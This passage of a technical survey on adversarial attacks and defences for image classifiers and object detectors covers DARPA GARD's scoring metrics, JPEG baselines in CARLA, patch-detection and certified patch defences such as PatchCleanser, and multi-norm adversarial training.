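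The targets rose with each phase of the programme. Each cell gives the DFOM and then the DIBD that a defence had to exceed.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The two scores are closely related. Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD by N − P gives

$$\mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)} = \frac{\mathrm{DFOM\ of\ the\ new\ defence}}{\mathrm{DFOM\ of\ the\ baseline}}$$

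A DFOM above 1 would mean the defended model performed better under attack than the original model did without one, which should be rare. A DIBD above 100 is therefore possible only if the baseline recovers less than about 1% of the loss, so the final target for sound and video could be met only where the existing defence was practically useless. For still images, a DIBD above 3 requires a baseline that recovers less than a third of the loss.

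DARPA preferred the DIBD for comparing results across scenarios, because a consistent baseline would account for how hard each scenario is to defend. DARPA gave the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues as an example of a baseline, but Armory uses JPEG compression for its street scenes. Changing the baseline changes the DIBD even if the new defence performs the same.

Scores also vary with the sample of inputs, and the targets had to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. DARPA presumably meant that nine in ten samples should reach the target, but the phrase could mean that only the best tenth needed to reach it.

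Neither score includes the defended model's clean accuracy. DARPA also planned to consider other measures, including false alarms, computing time and energy use. It accepted that a defence could reach its target and still require too many resources to be practical.

### What JPEG compression achieved

JPEG compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail. As a defence, it might also discard some of the pattern that misleads the detector. The first five rows of the table use mAP figures from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, which cover street-level and overhead views. The last two use figures from Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which cover the tracking of several pedestrians, and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, which covers the tracking of one. The DFOM column is simple arithmetic on these figures, and Armory did not publish it. All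 seven rows are based on 20 images or videos.

| Scenario | Attack | N | P | M | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street level, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street level, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Street level, colour only | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.14 |
| Overhead, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
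| Overhead, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Several pedestrians, video | Robust DPatch | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.00 |
| One pedestrian, video | Adversarial texture | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The top two rows describe the same defence on the same images. Against Robust DPatch, its DFOM is (0.89 − 0.81)/(0.90 − 0.81), or about 0.89, above the Phase 2 target for images. Against Adversarial Patch, it is (0.57 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50), or about 0.18, below the Phase 1 target. A DFOM therefore can't be interpreted without the name of the attack, and an evaluator interested in security should give the most weight to the lowest DFOM.

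The higher figure is also uncertain. Robust DPatch reduced the detector's performance so little that, with results rounded to two decimal places, the true DFOM could be anywhere between about 0.78 and 1. On a separate development set of 31 images, the same calculation gives JPEG 0.64 against Robust DPatch and 0.48 against Adversarial Patch. JPEG did better against Robust DPatch, the weaker attack, on both sets, but the gap was far smaller on the development set.

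The choice of measure matters as well. These are the street-level results for Adversarial Patch with both sensors.

| Measure | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| True positive rate | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Disappearance rate | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Hallucinations per image | 1.0 | 22.55 | 13.70 |

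The attack mostly made the detector report objects that did not exist. It also hid about a fifth of the real objects, but rarely made the detector confuse one object with another. Calculating the DFOM from the true positive rate instead of mAP raises it from 0.18 to 0.42. Which figure is more useful depends on the scenario, since braking for nonexistent objects and failing to detect pedestrians are different dangers.

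Adding a depth camera improved the detector more than it protected it from attack. Without a defence, Adversarial Patch reduced mAP by 0.41 with colour alone (from 0.79 to 0.38) and by 0.40 with both sensors, although adding depth roughly halved the number of hallucinations under attack. In an overhead test that set the depth change at only 3 centimetres, the attack still cut mAP from 0.58 to 0.19, so the coloured pattern probably caused most of that drop.

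Some of JPEG's apparent benefit may be unrelated to attacks. In the overhead scenes with both sensors, the defended system's mAP without an attack was 0.70, and the undefended system's was 0.66. Under either attack, the defended system's advantage was only 0.02, so it lost slightly more accuracy to each attack than the undefended system did.

In tracking several pedestrians, the compression defence lowered the HOTA score, which combines how well the system detects people with how well it follows each person from frame to frame. The attack alone reduced the score from 0.55 to 0.48. Compression alone reduced it to 0.42, nearly twice the drop, and the two together reduced it to 0.34.

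The DIBD is also misleading when the baseline defence makes tracking worse. With JPEG as the baseline in this scenario, a perfect defence would get (0.55 − 0.48)/(0.34 − 0.48), or −0.5. A defence that reduced HOTA to 0.20 would get 2, which counts as an improvement on the baseline under DARPA's rule. With a single pedestrian, where the score is the average IoU, the formula works as intended but the target cannot be met. Compression recovered 0.02 of a loss of 0.37, so a perfect defence would have a DIBD of only about 18.5, against a final target of 100 for video.

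In DAPRICOT, the attacker must instead make the detector label the patch as a particular object. For such attacks, Armory's *Measurement Overview* recommends measuring the defence by accuracy on the true labels and the attack by agreement with the attacker's chosen label. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* reports the second measure. Masked PGD, which applies projected gradient descent only within the patch, succeeded in 99% of cases with or without JPEG compression as a defence. Robust DPatch succeeded in 56% of cases without compression and 61% with it.

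### What the scenarios left untested

All these results are for a simple baseline. Scores comparing GARD's own defences with the programme's targets do not appear to be public, though unpublished technical reports to DARPA may contain some, so outsiders cannot check how close the programme came to a DFOM of 0.95.

The baseline results also have gaps. For colour-only street scenes and for the tracking of several pedestrians, Armory has no figures for the stronger attack, Adversarial Patch, against the JPEG defence, because that version of JPEG did not supply the gradients the attack needs. A workaround had existed since 2018, in which the attacker runs the real compression to see how the model responds but calculates the gradient as if the compression had left the image unchanged.

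Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used a version of this technique against the simulator. GARD's seventh evaluation had inserted its patches digitally into scenes from CARLA. Xu and colleagues, partly funded by GARD, recreated the 20 overhead scenes so that CARLA could render the patches like any other surface, with full lighting and shadows. With a harmless picture on the screen, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was about 43%.

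A patch designed without accounting for CARLA's rendering reduced this only to 38.7%, but one designed to account for the rendering reduced it to 0%. Digital insertion can therefore exaggerate a particular patch's effect, because the patch may not work under realistic lighting. But that failure does not show that the detector is safe, because a better-informed attacker can design a patch that works.

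Xu and colleagues then limited the attacker to faint changes to a painting on the screen, at most 8/255 per colour value. Average precision still fell to 4.2%. GARD's rules allowed such patches, since they set no limit on the pattern, but nothing in its baseline attacks favoured inconspicuous patches. A defence that detects garish patterns could do well against those attacks and miss this one. Xu and colleagues did not test any defences, so it is unknown how well existing ones would work against this attack.

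Simulation makes it easy to find out what a defence depends on, because a tester can change one condition and keep the rest of the scene the same. Liu and colleagues tried a defence that removes the background of a video, including any patch on a wall behind the people. It worked well with a fixed camera but no longer removed the patch when they made the camera move slightly. Another defence, trained on low-resolution images, found the patch in a low-resolution scene but marked harmless areas and the wrong location in a high-resolution one. These demonstrations used single examples, but they are more useful for understanding the cause of a failure than an average DFOM is.

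More recent tests of dedicated patch defences have found similar weaknesses. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two defences trained on INRIA, a dataset of pedestrian photographs. Both did well on INRIA, but on high-resolution driving images they often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and one mistook buildings for patches. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) tested two patch removers in CARLA after retraining them on attacked scenes from the simulator. The removers completely removed noisy patches but failed to detect a patch with a pattern that resembled its surroundings.

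## Printed patches: detection, removal and guarantees for every position

In the physical world, attackers have trouble using faint changes to every pixel. Huang (2023), in *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach*, gives four reasons: noisy surroundings distort such changes, cameras may miss them, printing weakens them, and nobody can alter the entire background of a scene. A printed patch avoids these problems because its colours can be as strong as the attacker likes, though it is limited mainly by its area.

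Printed patches suit scenario-based defence because a patch covers only one region of the image, and hiding that region defeats the attack whatever is printed there. A defender can try to find and erase the patch, or hide every possible position in turn. The second approach takes more computation but can provide a proof that the defence works wherever the patch is placed.

### Finding and erasing a patch

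*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), developed with GARD funding, is a defence of the first type. It cleans each image before passing it to an ordinary object detector.

A small network, the segmenter, estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch and marks every pixel whose probability exceeds 0.5. It first trains on 55,000 attacked images. An attacker who knows about the segmenter would design a patch that it misses, so a second training stage uses PGD to generate such patches and teaches the segmenter to mark them. This stage needs no human labelling because the training program places the patches itself, so their locations are already known.

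The segmenter may still mark only part of a patch, so a further step, shape completion, fills in the rest. Suppose the designer knows that the patch is a square of 100 × 100 pixels. The algorithm compares the marked pixels with every possible square of that size and blacks out each square that differs from them by no more than a chosen fraction of the square's area. If the segmenter's marks are within that fraction of the true patch, the entire patch is guaranteed to be blacked out. However, nobody has proved that the segmenter always comes that close, and an attacker can try to stop it from doing so.

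Liu and colleagues tested Segment and Complete on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. A 100 × 100 patch reduced the undefended detector's mAP from 49.0% to 14.4%. The defence raised it to 45.0%, and to 44.0% against an adaptive attack. JPEG compression, the baseline in Armory's street scenes, reached 37.2% against the ordinary attack but 18.0% against an adaptive one. Most of Segment and Complete's robustness to adaptive attack came from the second training stage, which raised the segmenter's mAP from 18.7% to 40.5%. Shape completion added the last 3.5 points.

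The evidence from real patches is more limited. On 138 photographs from APRICOT, the defence reduced the number of successful attacks from 11 (7.97%) to 3 (2.17%). Few of the attacks worked even without a defence, partly because the patches were designed for other detectors.

### Eleven defences on the same patches

Designers had mostly tested their defences on patches, sizes and positions of their own choosing. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences under common conditions. They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 patches, and applied each patch to 1,000 images. The task was to detect people, and most of the patches were designed to hide anyone who wore them. The attackers knew the detector but, in the main comparison, did not tailor the patches to the defence.

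The table gives the average precision for people, in per cent, for the nine defences without certificates. "Lowest" is the result for the worst combination of detector and attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean under attack | Lowest | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – | 92.7 |
| NutNet | Areas that a model trained on clean images reconstructs badly | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 |
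| PAD | Areas unrelated to their surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | Objects resembling the patches it was trained on | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 |
| Adversarial YOLO | "Patch" as an extra class of object | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 |
| Segment and Complete | Pixels marked by its segmenter | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense information | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 |
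| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | Areas that a diffusion model identifies as altered | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 |

The top three defences have almost the same average score, but NutNet's lowest score is about nine points better than the next best, though it loses three points on clean images. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a moving car.

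Accurate patch detection did not guarantee good protection. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet let fewer attacks succeed. Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 printed patches with a phone at various distances, angles and light levels. PAD found and removed the patches in these photos, but it also mistook people for patches and erased them, so it did worse than many other defences.

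### Why natural-looking patches get through

Some attackers use generative models to make a patch that looks like an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog. Against two such patches, Segment and Complete changed average precision by −0.01 and +0.19 points, because it marked almost none of either patch. PAD raised average precision the most, by 9.7 and 13.4 points, but it had raised it by 28 to 37 points against three conventional patches.

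These patches evade defences better but do less damage, apparently because making them look natural weakens the attack. Without any defence, average precision was 73.5% and 71.2% under the two natural-looking patches, compared with 34% to 44% under the conventional ones. A detector protected by Segment and Complete therefore still had higher average precision under the dog picture (73.5%) than under the conventional AdvPatch (52.4%).

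Earlier researchers had argued that natural-looking patches blend in because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and conventional patches. When they compared the patches' overall statistics, however, the conventional ones resembled each other and the natural-looking ones differed from them. This suggests that a defence trained on conventional patches fails on anything that looks different. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* supports this explanation with an exception, a conventional patch that was also statistically unusual and also got past NAPGuard and Adversarial YOLO.

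Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by retraining three defences on their varied collection, which raised average precision by 15.09 points on average. The gain was about 29 points for two attack methods left out of the retraining, compared with about 10 for the five included. Much of the larger gain came from Segment and Complete, which rose from 4.2% to 71.3% against a rectangular patch. Adversarial YOLO gained only four points against the same patch. Training on varied patches thus helps against some unforeseen ones, but the benefit depends heavily on the defence.

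### What withstood adaptive attacks

Zheng and colleagues also attacked each defence using knowledge of how it works. PAD's performance fell only slightly, but the attack easily bypassed Segment and Complete. This contradicts the original results for Segment and Complete, even though the benchmark reused Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack. Liu and colleagues computed a separate patch for each image and placed it at random, whereas the benchmark used one smooth pattern for all images and attached it to every person. Neither paper shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

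According to Zheng and colleagues, three things helped: complex models, randomness, and a focus on properties that all patches share. The first two give little reason for confidence. PAD relies on Segment Anything, a large general-purpose model. The attackers could not trace gradients through that model, so they attacked PAD only indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. Somebody may yet find a way round this obstacle, as with earlier defences that merely obstructed gradients. DIFFender's randomness is a similar obstacle.

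The third reason is more convincing. Zmask looks for excessive signals inside the network, and Jedi looks for dense information in the image. A patch seems to need these properties to outweigh the rest of the picture, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. But Zmask and Jedi were among the least effective defences even before the attackers adapted.

### PatchCleanser: hiding every possible position

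*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) works with any image classifier and does not need to locate the patch. It starts from a set of masks, blank rectangles that each hide part of the image. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask must hide all of it. If the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. Otherwise a patch could extend past the edge of one mask without fitting inside the next.

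The defence then classifies an image as follows.

1. It applies each mask separately and records the classifier's answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it notes the most common answer and examines every mask that gave a different one. It keeps that mask in place, adds each mask in the set as a second mask, and classifies the results.
3. If all these two-mask answers agree, the defence returns the answer they share. If they differ, it rejects the first mask's answer and goes on to the next dissenting mask.
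4. If no dissenting answer survives, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

If the first mask hides the patch, the image becomes harmless, and adding a second mask should not change the classifier's answer. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks tried will hide it and probably change the answer.

Suppose a picture of a stop sign is ten columns wide and a patch is two columns wide. Three masks are enough to hide the patch wherever it is placed. A hides columns 1–4, B hides 4–7 and C hides 7–10. The classifier outputs "stop" for the clean picture under each mask alone and under each pair of masks. An attacker then places the patch over columns 5 and 6, which only B hides. The table shows two possible attacks.

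| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answers under A, B, C | yield, stop, yield | yield, stop, stop |
| Most common answer | yield | stop |
| Dissenting mask | B | A |
| Answers with a second mask A, B, C | stop, stop, stop | yield, stop, yield |
| Result | All agree, so return "stop" | They differ, so reject "yield" and return "stop" |

In the first attack, the patch wins the vote in the first round and still fails.

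### Why no patch can change the answer

The proof requires a mask set M that hides every possible patch and a clean image x with the right label y. It also requires the classifier F to be right under every pair of masks, including the same mask used twice:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in M$$

Here ⊙ means applying a mask. Now let the attacker add any patch of the assumed size, and let m* be a mask that hides it. With m* in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. Every answer that involves m* is therefore y, whatever the patch contains. The defence can return an answer at three points, and it cannot be wrong at any of them:

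- It returns a unanimous answer in the first round. One of those answers came from m* and is y, so the unanimous answer is y.
- It returns a dissenting answer after a unanimous second round. One of the second masks was m*, which gave y, so the unanimous answer is again y.
- It returns the most common answer because no dissenting one survived. If that answer were wrong, m* would have dissented from it with the answer y. In its second round, every answer would have involved m* and been y, so the defence would have returned y before reaching this point.

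Certifying an image requires only the clean version and its correct label. A computer applies every pair of masks to the image and checks each prediction against the label, which takes 666 predictions with the usual 36 masks. It does not have to simulate any attack, because the proof covers attackers who know everything about the defence.

### Accuracy and computing cost

Earlier certified defences mostly relied on networks that examine small regions separately, so a patch could corrupt only a few regions. Such networks classify clean images less accurately. *PatchBlock* (2026), which presents an uncertified defence for small devices, lists results for older methods against one patch attack on ImageNet. Two certified defences of this type kept 31% and 35% accuracy, while four uncertified ones kept between 54% and 67%.

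PatchCleanser can use a stronger classifier. In 2021, it reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier certified accuracy was 26.0%. Without the defence, the same classifier reached 84.8% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, PatchCleanser reached 98.7% clean accuracy and 89.1% certified accuracy.

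With 36 masks, it took about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer masks cut this to 0.08 seconds, but each mask then had to be larger and hid more of the object, so certified accuracy fell to 44.3%. The earlier methods took from 0.01 to nearly 5 seconds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The defence in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses one round of masks, arranged so that several masks, k in total, hide each possible patch. If the classifier's predictions on the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Lyu, Lin and colleagues claim a large improvement, reporting 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% clean accuracy.

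Their theorems prove that the masks cover every position, but not that this rule returns the right label. Suppose k is 6, an attacker makes a wrong label appear under exactly six of the masks that leave the patch visible, and the right label appears more than six times. The rule as described then picks the wrong label. It is unclear whether an attacker could do this in practice, but a certificate has to rule it out. The 75.5% is therefore less firmly established than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

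The claim that CertMask is more efficient than PatchCleanser is also uncertain. For a 2% patch and the reported settings, the formula in *CertMask* gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser starts with 36 predictions and adds 36 more for each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, so one round with CertMask could take longer than two with PatchCleanser.

Other defences offer a weaker guarantee that the system will give a warning whenever a patch causes a wrong answer. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) calls this certified detection, as opposed to certified recovery of the right label. The proof needs only one mask at a time. If the classifier is right on the clean image under every mask, then any wrong answer caused by a patch will differ from the answer under the mask that hides the patch, which triggers the warning.

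Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this to some images that the classifier mislabels under certain masks. Their system, HiCert, also warns when the classifier's confidence is low under any mask, which catches attacks that comparing labels alone would miss. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, its certified accuracy was within 0.1 points of its clean accuracy, compared with 9.1 points for the best earlier method.

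This nearly closes the gap, but only for warnings. An attacker can still trigger a warning at will, which may be harmless at a staffed checkpoint but not in a driverless car. Zhou and colleagues also accept that stricter warnings leave the system fewer clean images to use automatically.

Both kinds of certificate apply to a clean test image with a known label. In use, the system receives an unlabelled image that may already contain a patch. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how often the defence will hold, not a guarantee for any particular new image. Huang gives an example in which an attacked image passes the test for certified detection. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this problem by seeking certificates for images that already carry a patch.

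### Object detectors

A detector must find an unknown number of objects, so a defence has no single answer to protect. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) certifies a narrower property, that a patch cannot hide particular objects. It runs an ordinary detector on many partly masked copies of the image, so that some show the object without the patch. The guarantee does not cover attacks that make the detector report objects that do not exist.

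The 2025 benchmark included ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, a certified defence from 2021 that warns when a patch may be hiding something. The table shows measured rather than guaranteed average precision for detecting people, in per cent, using the YOLOv3 detector and one conventional attack method.

| Defence | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 68.3 |
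| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 68.9 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 |

The uncertified defences score much higher, so a guarantee still lowers a detector's measured performance considerably, whereas PatchCleanser barely reduces a classifier's clean accuracy.

### How far the assumptions hold

The PatchCleanser proof depends on an upper limit for the patch's size. If the designer sets this limit too low, a patch may stick out from under every mask and the proof fails. A higher limit is safer but reduces certified accuracy. On ImageNet, with images 224 pixels wide, certified accuracy falls from 62.1% for a square patch about 32 pixels wide to 46.1% for 64 pixels and 20.5% for 112. The designer also has to assume a minimum camera distance, because halving the distance to a printed patch roughly quadruples its area in the image.

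ObjectSeeker's designers say its masks work without knowledge of the patch's shape, size or location. Zheng and colleagues say ObjectSeeker requires limits on the size and number of patches. Both claims can be right, because a defence can choose its masks without this information and still have a certificate that covers only a stated set of patches.

The shape and number of patches also affect how many images can be certified. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal tested 500 ImageNet images and certified 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image. When they allowed any rectangle of the same area, from a thin strip to a square, they certified 49.8%. They certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% square. With two patches, the first round must try pairs of masks, and 36 masks form 630 pairs. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises steeply with the number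 of patches, so an attacker with a handful of stickers can make it impractical.

The strictest assumption is that nothing changes outside the patch, because the proof requires the attacked and clean images to be identical once a mask hides the patch. A real printed patch may cast a shadow or cause the camera to adjust its exposure, which alters other pixels. Such accidental changes are often harmless, but an attacker could deliberately combine a patch with faint noise or different lighting. Certificates based on random noise cover some small changes across an entire image, but a certificate for patches alone gives no guarantee against the combination.

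## Training one model against several kinds of perturbation

The most direct way to defend against several kinds of attack is to list their perturbation sets and train one model against all of them. Combining separate models, each trained against one set, may not work. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, point out that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of perturbation, may be robust to neither, because each kind can still mislead the classifier that is robust to the other.

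### Two training objectives

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to extend adversarial training to a list of sets S₁, …, Sₙ. The average objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

and the maximum objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{i} \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

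Training with either objective starts by running one attack per perturbation set on each training image. The average objective then trains the model on all the attacked versions, while the maximum objective uses only the version with the highest loss. Suppose three attacks on one image produce losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4. The average loss, 1.0, can fall even if the model improves only on the two attacks it already handles well, whereas the maximum, 2.4, falls only if the model improves on the third.

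The maximum objective is ordinary adversarial training with the union of the listed sets as S(x). It therefore suits defence against an attacker who picks the most damaging kind of change for each image. Either objective takes a lot of computation, because training against three sets requires three times as many rounds of attack as training against one.

### Why union accuracy can be low

Union accuracy depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same images. The table shows two imaginary models tested on six images.

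| Image | Attacks that fool model A | Attacks that fool model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 |
| 2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 |
| 3 | ℓ2 | none |
| 4 | ℓ2 | none |
| 5 | ℓ1 | none |
| 6 | ℓ1 | none |
| Accuracy against each attack | 67% | 67% |
| Union accuracy | 0% | 67% |

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, describe these two extremes. If a₁, …, aₙ are the separate accuracies, then

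$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - a_i)\right) \;\le\; \text{union accuracy} \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

Models trained on several norms mostly fail on the same images under different attacks. Tramèr and Boneh found that, for most images, their models withstood either every listed kind of change or none. The failures overlap less when the attacks have less in common. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) tested a model on six kinds of change absent from its training, including artificial fog and snow. The model kept at least 40.2% accuracy against each kind and 50.9% on average, but it classified only 26.1% of images correctly under all six.

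### A setting where two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for one simple kind of data, no model can resist two particular kinds of change at once. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and numbers x₀, x₁, …, x_d. x₀ is a strong clue to the label, equal to y with a fixed probability, say 95%, and to −y otherwise. Each of the others is a weak clue, equal to ηy plus noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

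Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.02. One weak clue barely helps predict the label, but the sum of all of them averages 200 for one label and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore matches the label about 98% of the time.

The ℓ∞ attacker may change each number by up to 2η, here 0.04. The ℓ1 attacker may change the numbers by up to 2 in total. The table shows the accuracy of two simple classifiers under each attack.

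| Classifier | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong clue | 95%, because 0.04 is too little to reverse it | 0%, because a change of 2 turns +1 into −1 |
| Sign of the sum of weak clues | 2%, because 10,000 small changes move the sum by 400 | 98%, because the sum moves by only 2 |

No classifier can do well against both attacks. If the ℓ∞ attacker lowers every weak clue by 0.04 in an example labelled +1, the weak clues average −0.02 and the strong clue is still +1 with 95% probability. If the ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong clue in an example labelled −1, that clue becomes +1 with 95% probability and the weak clues still average −0.02. The two attacked examples follow the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same happens with the labels swapped. The error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which a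 model could match by always answering +1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts. If the attacker can move the strong clue to any of N positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

The theorem sets no limit for natural images. Its perturbation radii are just large enough to make attacked examples of one class indistinguishable from attacked examples of the other. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a cat and altering a few pixels in a photograph of a dog does not make the two images the same, and a person can usually still tell them apart. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their data are much simpler than real data, and suggest only that current models rely on superficial patterns that share some properties with the weak clues.

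### The trade-off on real images

Tramèr and Boneh then looked for the same conflict in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a model trained only on ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them at a radius of 4/255, and one trained only on ℓ1 changes kept 66.2% at a radius of about 7.8. Without any trade-off, a single model could reach a union accuracy of 66.2%. Training with the maximum objective gave 61.1%, and training with the average objective gave 59.4%. Both results are moderately lower than 66.2% but far better than the 16.4% union accuracy of the model trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

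On MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, separate models did well in each of the three norms, but a model trained on all three kept only about 50% accuracy, partly because of a flaw in the training. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the model could resist ℓ∞ attacks by ignoring any pixel below a brightness threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past that threshold, but PGD cannot find these changes because the gradient is zero until a pixel crosses it. Attacks that use no gradients showed that the model had learned to block the training attacks without becoming robust. The low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of an unavoidable conflict between the norms than it first appears.

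### Cheaper training for three norms

Later researchers tried to match the union accuracy of the maximum objective with less computation. Jiang and Singh compare the main methods on CIFAR-10, using the usual radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. Every model is a ResNet-18, a small network, trained from scratch and tested with AutoAttack. The figures for the older methods come from a 2022 paper by Croce and Hein.

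| Method | Attacks run per training image | Clean accuracy (%) | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average objective | 3 | 84.6 | 40.1 |
| Maximum objective | 3 | 80.4 | 44.0 |
| SAT | 1 | 83.9 | 40.4 |
| MSD | 1, with three candidates per round | 81.1 | 43.9 |
| E-AT | 1 | 82.2 | 42.4 |
| RAMP | 2, plus training on clean images | 81.2 | 44.6 |

SAT picks one of the three norms at random for each attack. Multi-steepest descent (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter published in 2020, merges the three attacks into one. In each round, it tries one step per norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm, and keeps the step that gives the highest loss. The attack can switch norms between rounds.

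E-AT, by Croce and Hein, trains on ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations, chosen at random. It skips ℓ2 because, at the usual radii, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls together cover most of the ℓ2 ball. This shortcut fails at other radii. When Jiang and Singh tripled the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was 25.5%, while the maximum objective reached 35.6%.

Croce and Hein also showed that a designer can take a model trained on one norm and briefly fine-tune it on another, which requires much less computation than training from scratch. But the model can lose its earlier robustness. Jiang and Singh found that an ℓ∞-trained model lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single pass through the training images with ℓ1 attacks.

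RAMP is designed to limit this loss. It attacks each image in two norms and trains on the worse result, as the maximum objective does. For images that the model still classifies correctly under the first norm, it adds a penalty if the model's outputs under the two attacks differ. It also trains a copy of the model on clean images and, layer by layer, keeps the part of the copy's update that points in the same direction as the update from attacked images. RAMP needs more computation than E-AT and less than the maximum objective.

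RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over the maximum objective is about as large as the variation between training runs, so on this network five years of work mostly reduced the computation needed for training. Larger networks helped more. RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 when it started from a much larger model that had been ℓ∞-trained with extra data. On ImageNet its best union accuracy was 29.1%, compared with 23.4% for E-AT on the same network, but its clean accuracy and ℓ∞ accuracy were each 2.4 points lower.

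### Choosing among 21 attacks

Running every attack at every training step becomes impractical when there are many attacks. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on 21 attacks but run only one per step. The attacks include one for each of the three norms, one based on perceived similarity, and 17 that make visible changes such as blur, fog and JPEG artefacts.

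To measure how much the attacks conflict, they first fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model briefly on one attack at a time and recorded the change in accuracy against the others. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most of the visible changes, but training on most of the visible changes reduced robustness to norm attacks. Overall, the losses in robustness outweighed the gains.

Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must divide his money between slot machines with unknown payouts, playing the ones that have paid well but also trying the others. CAS gives each attack v the score

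$$\exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log \sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

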